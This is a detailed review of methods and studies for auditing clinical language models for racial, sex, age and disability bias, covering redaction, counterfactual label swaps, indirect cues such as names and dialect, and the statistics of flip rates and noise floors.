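A model's writing can also reveal a patient's race. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, summarize hospital stays, then trained a simple word-counting classifier to predict the patient's recorded race from the summaries. The classifier was right 33.5% of the time, compared with 20% by chance for five equally common groups, although fewer than 1% of the summaries named a racial group. Accuracy was 32.8% with doctors' summaries, so the model was probably passing on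 cues from the record rather than adding its own. Telling the model to stay neutral about race reduced accuracy only slightly, to 33.1%, and led it to mention "race," "ethnicity" or similar words in 46% of its summaries.

For *Beyond the Name* (2026), the résumé study that Young and Matthews cite, Chen and Xiao wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney. The résumés had no names and listed English as the only language, but each had a closing paragraph about activities and interests that suggested one of five ethnic backgrounds. Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69%, a difference that a test using only explicit cues would not have shown.

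None of these experiments tried to infer disability, which is the main gap. Age has been studied less than race or sex, though Adam and colleagues cite earlier work in which both age and sex were easy to predict from clinical notes.

### What gives a patient away

| Part of the record | Example | What it may suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Keisha Washington | Race, sex |
| Language and religion | A Russian interpreter; "Baptist" | National origin, race |
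| Diagnoses | Sickle cell disease; dementia | Race; age and disability |
| Medications | BiDil, a heart failure drug approved in 2005 specifically for Black patients | Race |
| Address and insurance | A Bronx zip code; Medicare, which mostly covers people over 65 | Race; age or disability |
| Examination findings | "Reddened," "pale," "bruising" | White race |
| The patient's own words | "Ain't," "gonna" | Race, through dialect |
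| Staff's descriptions | "Very demanding" | Race |

Several of these examples come from Adam and colleagues' lists of predictive words. Some reflect real differences in who gets a disease, but bruising and redness are no rarer in Black patients. Nurses may be missing these signs on darker skin. If so, the absence of these words from a note helps identify a patient as Black, and redaction can't remove that clue because there is no text to delete.

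Ordinary clinical vocabulary may reveal more about patients' race than stigmatizing language does. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* found that Black patients were more likely to have stigmatizing language in their records, but such language is too rare to identify most patients by itself. HealthDay's *EHR notes reveal potential racial bias in doctors perception of patient credibility* (2025) reports that terms undermining a patient's credibility appeared in only 0.82% of 13 million notes. In *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research*, a model predicted children's race or ethnicity with an average AUC of 0.72 from only the sleep-related keywords their doctors had used.

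*Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (2024) reports that when Llama 3 was asked to infer race from conversations with patients, it cited in one case the words "ain't" and "gonna" and the speaker's anger about a leak in their apartment. Linking that anger to race is a stereotype. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models could learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

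### A test a hospital can run

A hospital can repeat these experiments on its own notes without access to the model's weights:

1. Choose about 500 patients from each group, using what patients reported about themselves.
2. Delete the stated attribute with the software the hospital would use in practice.
3. Ask the deployed model to guess the attribute, let it answer "cannot tell," and have it rate its certainty.
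4. Train an ordinary classifier on redacted notes from *other* patients, and have it guess the same cases.
5. Compare both sets of guesses with chance.

For the third step, *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025) gives a ready-made prompt with a certainty scale from 1 (a guess based only on biases) to 5 (clear evidence in the record). With two groups of 500, random guessing will usually score between 47% and 53%, so 60% would be a clear sign that the records still contain information about the attribute. The groups need to be equal in size because if 80% of the patients were White, a program that always answered "White" would score 80% without using the records.

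A classifier trained on thousands of local notes labeled with patients' protected attributes can find patterns that a general-purpose model would miss. Asking the deployed model to guess those attributes gives a better estimate of what the clinical tool could infer, provided the model doesn't refuse to answer.

Models can also guess a patient's sex when the record gives no evidence of it. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 cases that contained no information about sex and made four models choose "male" or "female." GPT-4o mini chose "female" 70% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. All four labeled every cardiology case male and every psychiatry case female, but the 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so each of those patterns rests on very few cases. When the models could abstain, GPT-4o mini always did, and the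 others abstained in 58–84% of cases. A hospital testing whether a model can infer sex should therefore count correct guesses and ignore how confident or consistent the guesses are.

Duong and colleagues also found that models often choose whichever answer comes first, so the auditor should ask each question with the answers in both orders, and also without the note as a baseline. A model may also describe the wrong person. In court judgments, GPT-4o-mini identified the sex of the first person named almost perfectly (AUC 0.98), but its AUC for everyone else was 0.32, apparently because it kept answering about the first person. Similarly, if a pediatric note mostly quotes the mother, a model could report her sex instead of the child's.

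A score far below chance is also a warning that records may still reveal the attribute. Duong and colleagues swapped the sex words, writing "he" for "she," and the model was misled about the sex of 74% of the patients. This looked like excellent protection by some privacy measures, but once they told the model about the swap, it favored the correct sex for 80% of patients.

### What a guess proves

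Even if both guessers score no better than chance, the hospital can't certify that its notes don't reveal race, because a stronger guesser might succeed. Liu and colleagues trained one version of their summarizer to hide race. A classifier based on a medical language model got 20.7% right on its summaries, which is practically chance, but a simple word-counting classifier got 27.8% right. If they had run only the first test, they would have concluded that the summaries hid race.

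A result at chance also applies only to the notes and the attribute the hospital tested. New documentation software or a new clinic could introduce different cues.

Information that remains after redaction is most harmful when a hospital trains a model on its own past decisions. Adam and colleagues simulated this with real redacted notes and an invented treatment that eligible Black patients received 10 percentage points less often than eligible White patients. A model trained on those decisions recommended the treatment about 3 points less often for Black patients. When the gap in the training data was 30 points, the gap in the model's recommendations was nearly 10 points.

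A tool that can infer an attribute does not necessarily use it. Chen and Xiao's models could usually infer an applicant's background, but when they scored the same résumés for a job, background shifted the scores by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Most models shortlisted every applicant, so the shortlists could hardly have revealed a bias. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found that chest X-ray models also had small gaps in fairness between groups, even though they strongly encoded demographic information.

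A model that cannot infer a protected attribute can still produce disparities between groups. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models* found that models could not tell patients' age or sex from hand X-rays, and concluded that they were not using either to find fractures. That inference is reasonable for hand X-rays, but it would fail for the triage model that responds to "frequent visitor," which produces a racial gap without inferring anyone's race.

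### What redaction costs

Removing words that state demographic details seems to have little effect on average accuracy. GPT-4o-mini answered 73.0% of Duong and colleagues' exam questions correctly both before and after they neutralized the sex words. But the model could still infer many patients' sex from the rest of the text, so this result doesn't show that sex is irrelevant to diagnosis. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, hiding demographic details changed GPT-4's accuracy only slightly, and sometimes improved it. However, GPT-4's AUCs were only about 0.6 to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

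Redaction software can do more harm by removing clinical information. For *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), physicians reviewed 500 mistaken removals by each of several privacy tools. In one set of notes, 50–89% of the mistakes removed clinical information, and the physicians judged most of those losses serious. In another set the share was 3–18%, so a hospital would have to check its own notes.

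Trying to remove every trace of a patient's group is even worse, because much of what reveals the group is the medical content itself. When Liu and colleagues adjusted their summarizer until the medical classifier could identify the group no better than chance, the overlap between its summaries and the doctors' in medical problems, tests and treatments fell by about three-quarters.

Disability is probably the hardest attribute to redact because clinical details often reveal it. To hide it in Keisha Washington's note, the hospital would have to delete mentions of the wheelchair and the group home. In other notes, it would have to delete the diagnosis and much of the medication list. The model would then have less information about the patients for whom those details matter most.

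## Changing the stated race, sex, age or disability in otherwise identical cases

Most counterfactual tests of clinical models have changed a stated label. They run the same case twice, once with "a 58-year-old Black woman" and once with "a 58-year-old White woman." The published results seem to conflict. In one audit, changing the patient's sex and first name altered up to 44% of a model's triage decisions, while another found no reliable difference in more than a thousand comparisons. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how the auditors counted changes and what they compared them with.

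### Running the test

The auditor first chooses cases in which the decision could reasonably go either way, because a model that treats all crushing chest pain as an emergency will do so whatever the patient's race. The case also must not give the model the answer. In a pilot for their pain audit, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time, so the researchers had to remove the ratings before they could test the models. Keisha Washington's note gives her pain as 10 out of 10, so it would make a poor test of how a model rates pain.

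Next, the auditor writes one version of each case per group and changes as little else as possible. Changing "woman" to "man" also requires changing the pronouns and dropping cases that involve pregnancy or the prostate. Comparing one label with another is safer than comparing a label with no label, because adding any words to a case can change the model's answer.

Everything except the stated attribute has to stay fixed, including the prompt and the rest of the deployed configuration. In the pilot for *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the system declined a request about the reference patient, so the researchers sent it again with an added explanation that the cases were invented. They then found two apparent effects of patient identity, each in three of four cases, but had to discard both because the reference patient's prompt was different from the others.

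The auditor then runs each version several times, because a language model picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely next word. Some providers also accept a "seed," a number that fixes the random choices so that the auditor can use the same ones for both versions of a case.

Finally, the auditor compares each version with its partner and corrects for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,386 comparisons could produce up to about 69 "significant" results on average, even if identity had no effect on the model's answers. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. A less strict correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false.

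Running each case more times can't make up for having too few cases. With only six cases, the most lopsided result possible is for all six to move the same way, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. That result could not remain statistically significant after correction for testing seven patient groups.

### Flips, net differences and reruns

Suppose a hospital has 1,040 cases and asks a model whether each patient is urgent, once with the patient described as Black and once as White. The two answers differ in 125 pairs, a *flip rate* of 12%. Rerunning identical prompts changes the answer in 9% of cases, which is the noise floor. In 78 of the 125 flips, the model rates only the White version as urgent, and in the other 47, only the Black version. The *net difference* is therefore 31 cases, or 3 percentage points, against Black patients.

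It is tempting to subtract 9 from 12 and conclude that race changed 3% of the decisions. The answer happens to match the net difference, but the two figures measure different things. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + δ²

where δ is the change in the probability of a "yes" when the label changes. If the label lowered the chance of "urgent" by 3 points in every case, it would add only 0.03², or 0.09 points, to the flip rate. An excess of 3 points means that the label matters much more in some cases. It might flip 3% of the cases every time and leave the others alone. Or it might move most cases by about 17 points, some up and some down, so that the effects nearly cancel. Only repeated runs of each case under both labels can distinguish these possibilities.

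A flip rate no higher than the noise floor is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair. The net difference is a better guide to small effects because random changes fall equally on both groups. McNemar's test checks whether the changes split more unevenly than coin tosses would. A split of 78 to 47, or a more uneven one, would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But opposing effects can cancel out in a net difference, as Tschantz warned, so an auditor needs both the flip rate and the net difference.

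The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest net difference that a test would usually find. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a real effect of that size, Young and Matthews use

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × s / √n

Here n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% power. Each pair in the example scores +1, −1 or 0, so s² is 0.12 − 0.03², and s is about 0.345. To detect a difference of 3 points, n has to be (2.80 × 0.345 / 0.03)², or about 1,040 pairs, each using a different case. With 200 pairs the smallest detectable difference is nearly 7 points, and with 50 it is nearly 14.

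Running the cases through a model costs little. Young and Matthews paid under $15 for about 37,000 answers from commercial services. Writing a thousand realistic cases and having clinicians check them would cost far more.

### How often models contradict themselves

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the noise floor for a clinical agent, a model that makes a series of decisions from triage to prescribing. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each without changing anything. For the main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.7% of pairs of runs disagreed. The rate varied too much between decisions for a single average to describe them all. It was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria.

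Average instability ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, and the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest averages. An auditor therefore can't use a noise floor from another study. Most of the instability came from a few borderline decisions. The main model gave the same answer all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

Setting the temperature to zero removed inconsistent answers across repeated runs in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. A model on a commercial server still gave inconsistent answers 2.3% of the time. A hospital should test at the temperature it uses with patients, because results at zero can be very different. At zero, a model that slightly favors "urgent" for one group and "not urgent" for the other will change its answer to a borderline case every time the stated group changes.

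Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running both versions of each case repeatedly in mixed order and reporting each type of decision separately. Auditors should report each flip rate beside the noise floor for both versions, test the direction of the flips separately, and state the configuration.

Even comparing a label's effect with the noise from reruns may not be strict enough, because changing a label also changes the text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% of its answers when they only paraphrased one sentence. They also reanalyzed a study of how patients' sex and writing style affect two Llama models. Of 24 effects, 14 exceeded the noise from reruns, but only two of those exceeded the effect of a paraphrase that changed as many words.

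The paraphrase test can be too strict. Rewording a clinical case may change its meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and can hide a real effect. The test also measures the size of a change better than its direction. In a nonmedical test, Yang and colleagues found that changing a biography from male to female clearly shifted one model's answers away from "professor" and toward "nurse," even though the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did.

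### Audits that found differences

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published one of the largest stated-label audits in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for patients described as having high incomes, and more often recommended no further tests for those described as having low incomes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for patients labeled as LGBTQIA+ as for other groups. It also reports that the differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

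The effects of race were much smaller, at least in an earlier version of the study. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) used 500 cases and models from September 2024. Labeling a patient as Black, Native American, transgender or unhoused raised the urgency score by only 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. But GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for an unhoused patient than for one with no label.

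Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain these results, because it mostly cancels out in averages over so many answers. Omar and colleagues also repeated 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. A bigger weakness is that the earlier version compared each label with no label at all, so part of an effect could come from mentioning any identity. The 1.7 million outputs also cover only 1,000 medical cases.

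Some of the same researchers have since applied the method to a single symptom, dizziness. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 emergency cases and tested each in a neutral form and with 33 patient descriptions. They also examined the effect of clinical detail, since a description might matter less when the model has more medical facts.

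*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used records from a Boston emergency department to build 9,346 pairs of triage cases. The two cases in each pair differed only in the patient's sex and first name. Five models assigned each case a level on the standard US triage scale, from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent). The net differences below follow from the paper's reported flip rates and ratios.

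| Model | Pairs that flipped | Flips against women for each flip against men | Net difference | Pairs that flipped with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 1.8 points against men | 63.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.5 points against men | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 points against women | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 points against women | 0.5% |
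| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 points against women | 4.8% |

Young and Matthews treated any flip rate above 5% as more than chance, so all five models failed. But they measured rerun noise directly only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 repeated pairs disagreed. Once name, age and sex are removed, the two versions of a case should be the same text, so the flips in the last column are probably rerun noise, which suggests that 5% was far too low for some of the other models. If so, Nemotron's 43.8% flip rate is weak evidence that sex affected its answers. The noise might differ when the labels are present, and only rerunning the labeled cases would show whether it does.

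The evidence against DeepSeek is stronger, although removing the labels hardly changed its flip rate. Random flips should go against men and women equally often, but DeepSeek's went against women more than twice as often as against men. In chest pain cases, 91 flips went against women and 10 against men. The imbalance vanished when Young and Matthews removed name, age and sex. When they changed only the stated sex and kept the name, flips still went against women 1.57 times as often as against men. A flip rate can change little even when a model is biased, because a 4.4-point shift spread evenly over the cases would add only about 0.2 points to it.

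### Audits that found none

In the pain audit of November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations and analyzed 58,080 answers. They used six cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician. Each prompt identified the patient as a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, either explicitly or through a name. They compared the answers for each group with those for White men on the same case.

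Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 were significant at the usual 5% threshold, and none remained significant after the false discovery correction. Six remained significant after a weaker correction that covered one configuration and outcome at a time. All six favored Black patients, who were given slightly higher pain ratings or offered an opioid more often than White men. Changing the patient's identity altered answers only about half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt did.

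On the Q-Pain cases, no group's average pain rating differed from that of White men by more than 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the data ruled out differences much larger than a quarter of a point.

The opioid result is weaker. With the six original cases, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. With the 50 Q-Pain cases, they could not rule out a difference of up to 16 points in at least one comparison of how often a model offered an opioid. Also, 9 of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so few of their decisions were close enough for a label to change.

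A team led by another researcher named Young had already reported that neither race nor sex affected GPT-4's or Gemini's pain ratings, or their choice and dose of opioid. The team rewrote 40 real pain cases for every combination of race and sex. But it did not pair the answers or measure a noise floor, so it is unclear how large a difference the study could have missed.

### Why the audits disagree

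The audits largely agree on the effects of stated race. Omar and colleagues' earlier version found a shift of less than two points toward more urgent care for Black patients, and the few differences that remained after correction in the pain audit also favored Black patients. The triage audit did not change race. The large effects involved sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, income and housing. These studies do not show models giving patients less care because they are described as Black, although more urgent care is not always better, since it can mean unnecessary tests and procedures.

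The triage audit could also detect smaller effects than the pain audit. With 9,346 pairs and a flip rate of 12%, it could detect a net difference of about 1 point. The pain audit could easily have missed an effect on opioid decisions as large as the 4.4-point effect found for DeepSeek in triage. Its opioid results therefore don't contradict the triage findings, though its pain ratings are evidence against a large general bias.

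Some tasks leave more room for assumptions about the patient. A model can rate the pain of a broken femur from the description alone. But when it must decide whether an emergency patient needs a mental health assessment, and the case includes little about the patient's state of mind, the stated race, sex, age or disability may be the most suggestive information available. Even in pain cases, the effect of these details can depend on the model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested three Chinese models, reports that Qwen suggested lower pain medication needs for women.

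The wording of the prompt also affects the flip rate. When Young and Matthews told the triage models to reason step by step, GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate rose from 9.9% to 46.9% and DeepSeek's from 12.0% to 57.5%. Telling GPT-4.1-Nano to ignore demographics raised its flip rate to 38.1%. The models also agreed less with the original nurses in all three tests, and the researchers did not measure how often answers changed when an identical case was rerun under these prompts, so the models may simply have become more erratic. A hospital that adds a fairness instruction should test whether it helps.

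Newer models may be less biased, but that can't explain the whole disagreement. The triage and pain audits both appeared in 2026 and covered models from several of the same developers, including DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI.

Another possible cause is the format of the question. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) fixed their main test in advance and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked the models to rate job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, make yes-or-no decisions about them, or rank them in groups of four. They changed only the names, and no demographic difference remained statistically significant after correction in any format. In the rankings, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.11 positions. In standardized terms, that was about twice the largest demographic effect,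 but the data could not establish which effect was larger.

Showing a model several otherwise identical cases side by side was useless because the models rated them as tied every time, whether the people differed in race or only in a hobby. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what such a request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. An auditor should therefore show the model one case at a time or, if the hospital's software ranks patients, vary the medical details and the order.

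Vohra and Ravikiran also checked their method by planting artificial biases in the triage rankings. The method estimated a planted difference of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. A hospital can make a null result much more informative in the same way, by altering a known share of the model's answers and checking whether its analysis finds the change.

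The models in these audits are less capable than the strongest ones on sale in December 2026. A hospital that buys a newer model will have to run the test itself and repeat it when the developer updates the model.

### Age

Age often matters medically, so an auditor can either change it only within a range where the relevant guideline gives the same advice or run a case at every age from 40 to 90 and plot the answers. If the model suddenly becomes much less likely to recommend admission at 75 and no guideline mentions 75, clinicians should look into it. One-year changes are also useful as a control. Yang and colleagues, for example, changed an age from 28 to 29 as an edit that should make no difference.

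There is less evidence on age than on race or sex, and it is mixed. Young and Matthews' pain audit cites a triage study that compared its results with patients' later outcomes and found that age changed priorities in harmful ways. Yang and colleagues reanalyzed 70 nonmedical decision scenarios and found that, in two Llama models, varying race, sex and age had no larger effect than paraphrasing the scenario.

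Age can also change the effect of sex. In the triage audit, Gemini had 0.91 flips against women for each flip against men among patients aged 18 to 44. The ratio rose to 1.66 for ages 45 to 64 and 2.13 for those 65 and over. Young and Matthews found a similar trend in GPT-4.1-Nano but no clear trend in Nemotron or Mistral. Among real heart attack patients, younger women have fared worst compared with men, so an auditor who looked only for familiar human patterns might have checked the wrong age group.

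### Disability

Disability has received even less attention in these audits. Bellibatlu and colleagues list it as outside their scope, and the 23 patient groups in the earlier version of Omar and colleagues' paper did not include it. *EQUITRIAGE* does cite a review of 38 studies of bias in clinical language models that covers disability among other attributes, though. A hospital can't assume that reassuring results for race or sex also apply to disabled patients.

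A disability test is harder to design because "disabled" has no simple opposite to swap in. The auditor usually has to add a phrase such as "uses a wheelchair," and the extra words alone can change the answer. In their second control, Yang and colleagues measured how much the answers changed when they added an irrelevant sentence about a family member coming to the appointment. An auditor could use a similar control for disability by comparing "uses a wheelchair" with an equally long phrase such as "wears reading glasses."

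Auditors should use cases in which the disability has little bearing on the decision, such as a deaf patient with a broken wrist or a wheelchair user with an ear infection. They should test each disability separately, because a model might underestimate pain in a patient with an intellectual disability but treat a deaf patient like anyone else. Pooling the two groups' results would make the effect look smaller.

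Tests that change the stated disability should compare the diagnoses and examinations the model suggests, as well as the urgency it assigns. Doctors sometimes attribute a disabled patient's new symptom to the disability and miss its real cause, a mistake known as diagnostic overshadowing. A model could make the same mistake and still assign the correct triage level. For example, it could attribute an autistic patient's sudden agitation to autism when the cause is appendicitis.

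## Changing only indirect cues such as names, dialect and social circumstances

A model that answers identically for "a Black woman" and "a White woman" may still answer differently when the note only implies her race. Graders in post-training can easily spot an answer that treats a patient worse when the note calls her Black, but they will probably miss one that takes her less seriously because a nurse wrote that she "insists" she is in pain. This training could therefore make a model careful with explicit labels without changing how it responds to indirect cues.

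An indirect cue can affect an answer because the model infers the patient's group from it, or because the model responds to the wording itself, as the invented triage model did with "frequent visitor." Hiding the patient's race can't help if the model is responding to the wording.

### Building the test

The auditor deletes the stated attribute, changes one cue, and compares the two versions, taking the same precautions about reruns and pairing as in a stated-label test. The table shows how this could work with Keisha Washington's note.

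| Cue | Change to the note | What else the change may bring in |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Keisha Washington" becomes "Emily Walsh" | Apparent age and social class |
| Dialect | "Hurting real bad" becomes "very painful" | Formality, apparent education |
| Insurance | "Medicaid" becomes "private insurance" | Income, access to follow-up care |
| Housing | "Her group home" becomes "her apartment" | How much help she has at home |
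| Psychiatric history | Add "history of panic disorder" | Another possible explanation for symptoms |
| Equipment | Delete "uses a wheelchair" | Risk of pressure sores and urinary infections |
| Staff's wording | "Claims it is 10 out of 10" becomes "rates it 10 out of 10" | Possibly the clinician's real doubts |

The last column shows the main weakness of these tests. Every indirect cue also conveys other information, whereas changing a label replaces one word with a known meaning.

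### Names

In their pain audit, Young and Matthews ran every case a second time with race implied only by a name. They used two full names per group in their own six cases, such as Jamal Washington and DeShawn Jefferson for Black men, and ten first names per group in the Q-Pain cases. Studies of human care have found that Black and Hispanic patients get less treatment for pain, but no model rated pain reliably lower for Black or Hispanic names. On the Q-Pain cases, average pain ratings were slightly higher for Black patients than for White patients in 12 of 17 configurations with names and in 15 of 17 with stated race. The typical difference was 0.02 or 0.03 points out of 10, which is too small to show that stating race made the models more careful.

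Using two names per group helped show whether a difference came from the group or from a single name. One model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points above Greg Baker's but only 0.01 above Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the audit would have suggested a small bias against White men. Even the Greg Baker effect may be chance, since raising two of his 30 ratings by one point would have brought him level with the next-lowest name.

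A model can also pass a name test because it didn't infer the patient's race from the name. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, gave models distinctively Black first names and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. GPT-5.2 classified the user as Black in 9–36% of these prompts, depending on the list of names, and Llama 3.1 did so in 5–11%. Dasanaike's voter-file study showed that models can do much better when they also have a surname. An auditor should therefore ask the model, in a separate run, what it infers from each name. If it infers nothing, an equal result shows that the name had no effect, but not how the model would treat a patient whose race it had recognized.

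### Dialect and writing style

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models, including GPT-4, similar statements in African American English and standard American English and asked about the speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in invented criminal cases, convicted them and sentenced them to death more often. Yet when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the newer models gave mostly positive descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved what the models wrote when the group was named, but it had not removed their response to the dialect.

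Tonneau, Hofmann and colleagues tested how newer models respond to dialect, using questions such as whether two days of unexplained weight loss justified seeing a doctor. They used GPT-5 nano to rewrite 4,440 health questions in African American English, and a native speaker checked the rewrites. They did the same with questions about salaries and employment law.

Dialect still changed answers, but not always to the user's disadvantage. The largest effects were in OLMo 2, a small open model. Depending on the task, its outcomes for users writing in dialect ranged from 8% worse to 8% better than for those writing in standard English. OLMo 2 never identified these users as Black, so it was apparently responding to the language itself. GPT-5.2's health advice did not differ measurably according to whether it identified the user as Black. Text difficulty had a small effect, with each additional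 school grade of reading level making GPT-5.2 0.5 percentage points more likely to recommend care and Llama 3.1 1.2 points less likely.

These results are less alarming than Hofmann's, but the two studies used different kinds of questions. A stereotype about the speaker has much less room to influence a yes-or-no answer about a symptom than a judgment about which job suits the speaker.

Patients' writing also varies in ways other than dialect. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages to imitate vulnerable patients without changing the medical content. They made changes such as adding typos, extra spaces, hesitant phrases or exclamations. Typos and extra spaces, for instance, represented people with limited English or little experience with computers. The researchers asked GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med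 whether the patient in each of 208 messages should manage at home, come in, or have a test or referral.

"Colorful" language, such as "wow" and "really," had the largest effect. It raised the rate of changed answers about self-management by 13 percentage points, and the rate of changes toward self-management by 6.5 points. Intensifiers should make a symptom sound worse, so it is hard to see a medical reason for recommending less care. Most of the other edits raised the rate of changes toward self-management by 3 to 5 points, though the effect of typos was indistinguishable from zero. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9% increase in advice to self-manage, but in the paper that figure covers changed answers in either direction.

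When Gourabathina and colleagues inserted extra spaces into the text, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. An auditor who tests a writing style should therefore compare its effect across groups, even if every group is equally likely to write that way.

The edits were imperfect imitations of how real patients write. Llama 3 wrote the hesitant and colorful versions, and the colorful ones were 10–15% longer than the originals. Extra spaces are not known to be typical of messages from patients with limited English. A hospital could make its test cases more realistic by collecting real portal messages from these patients, finding how they differ from other messages, and editing the test cases to match.

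Human readers seem less sensitive to style than models are. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students answered the same three questions, and changes in gender and style affected their decisions less than the models'. But the students were more sensitive to AI-written text. When they read a summary of a simulated conversation about a case between two AI agents, they recommended fewer tests and more self-care than when they read the original case. A hospital whose doctors read AI summaries should therefore test the doctors' decisions after reading them as well as the model's recommendations.

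### Why the choice of cue can change the verdict

Tonneau and colleagues designed their 14.8 million prompts to test whether different cues for the same group produce the same result. They conveyed race and sex through names, real users' earlier conversations, and explicit statements, and used dialect for race only. For each prompt, they measured how much a cue changed the answer compared with no cue, then checked whether different cues for the same group changed the answers to the same prompts in the same way. A correlation of 1 would mean that the cues' effects matched exactly.

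| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from one list and names from another | 0.99 |
| Names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same type of cue | 0.98 |

The last row makes the others harder to interpret. If Black and White names changed answers almost identically, most of the change came from adding any line about the user's name. The low correlations between types of cue may therefore reflect the format of the cues more than race.

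Comparing Black and White users within one type of cue largely avoids this problem, but the results still conflicted. Tonneau and colleagues examined nine combinations of task and model. In eight, at least two cues gave opposite results, one favoring Black users and the other White users, and the difference between them was statistically clear. The result of an audit that used only one cue would have differed from the majority of cues on the direction of the racial difference 32% of the time. Dialect and earlier conversations differed most often, and names rarely did.

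With so many prompts, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so some of these reversals may be too small to matter to a patient. When cues disagree, the result that most of them give is not necessarily right. Still, because results can reverse between cues, a single number from one kind of cue cannot be reported as "the effect of race." Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each separately. A hospital can also choose cues that would reach its own software. For example, the way patients speak can reach a tool that writes notes from visits, but not one that reads only lab results and diagnoses.

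### Social circumstances

*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 circumstances, including insurance, housing, language and past emergency visits. Each had a favorable and an unfavorable sentence. For insurance, the favorable sentence was "The patient has comprehensive private insurance coverage", and the unfavorable one described an uninsured patient who delays care because of cost. Zhang added these sentences to the records of 220 real visits from MIMIC, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital, and asked GPT-4o-mini for a triage level.

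For about three-quarters of the circumstances, the favorable and unfavorable sentences led to significantly different average levels. Chance alone would produce one or two such results out of 32. The two sentences moved the level in opposite directions from the original for some circumstances and in the same direction for others. Zhang takes the shifts in the same direction as evidence that the model responds to certain words without understanding them. A simpler explanation is that adding almost any sentence to such a short record changes the answer. Zhang did not test this with an irrelevant sentence, so comparing the two versions with each other is more reliable than comparing either with the original.

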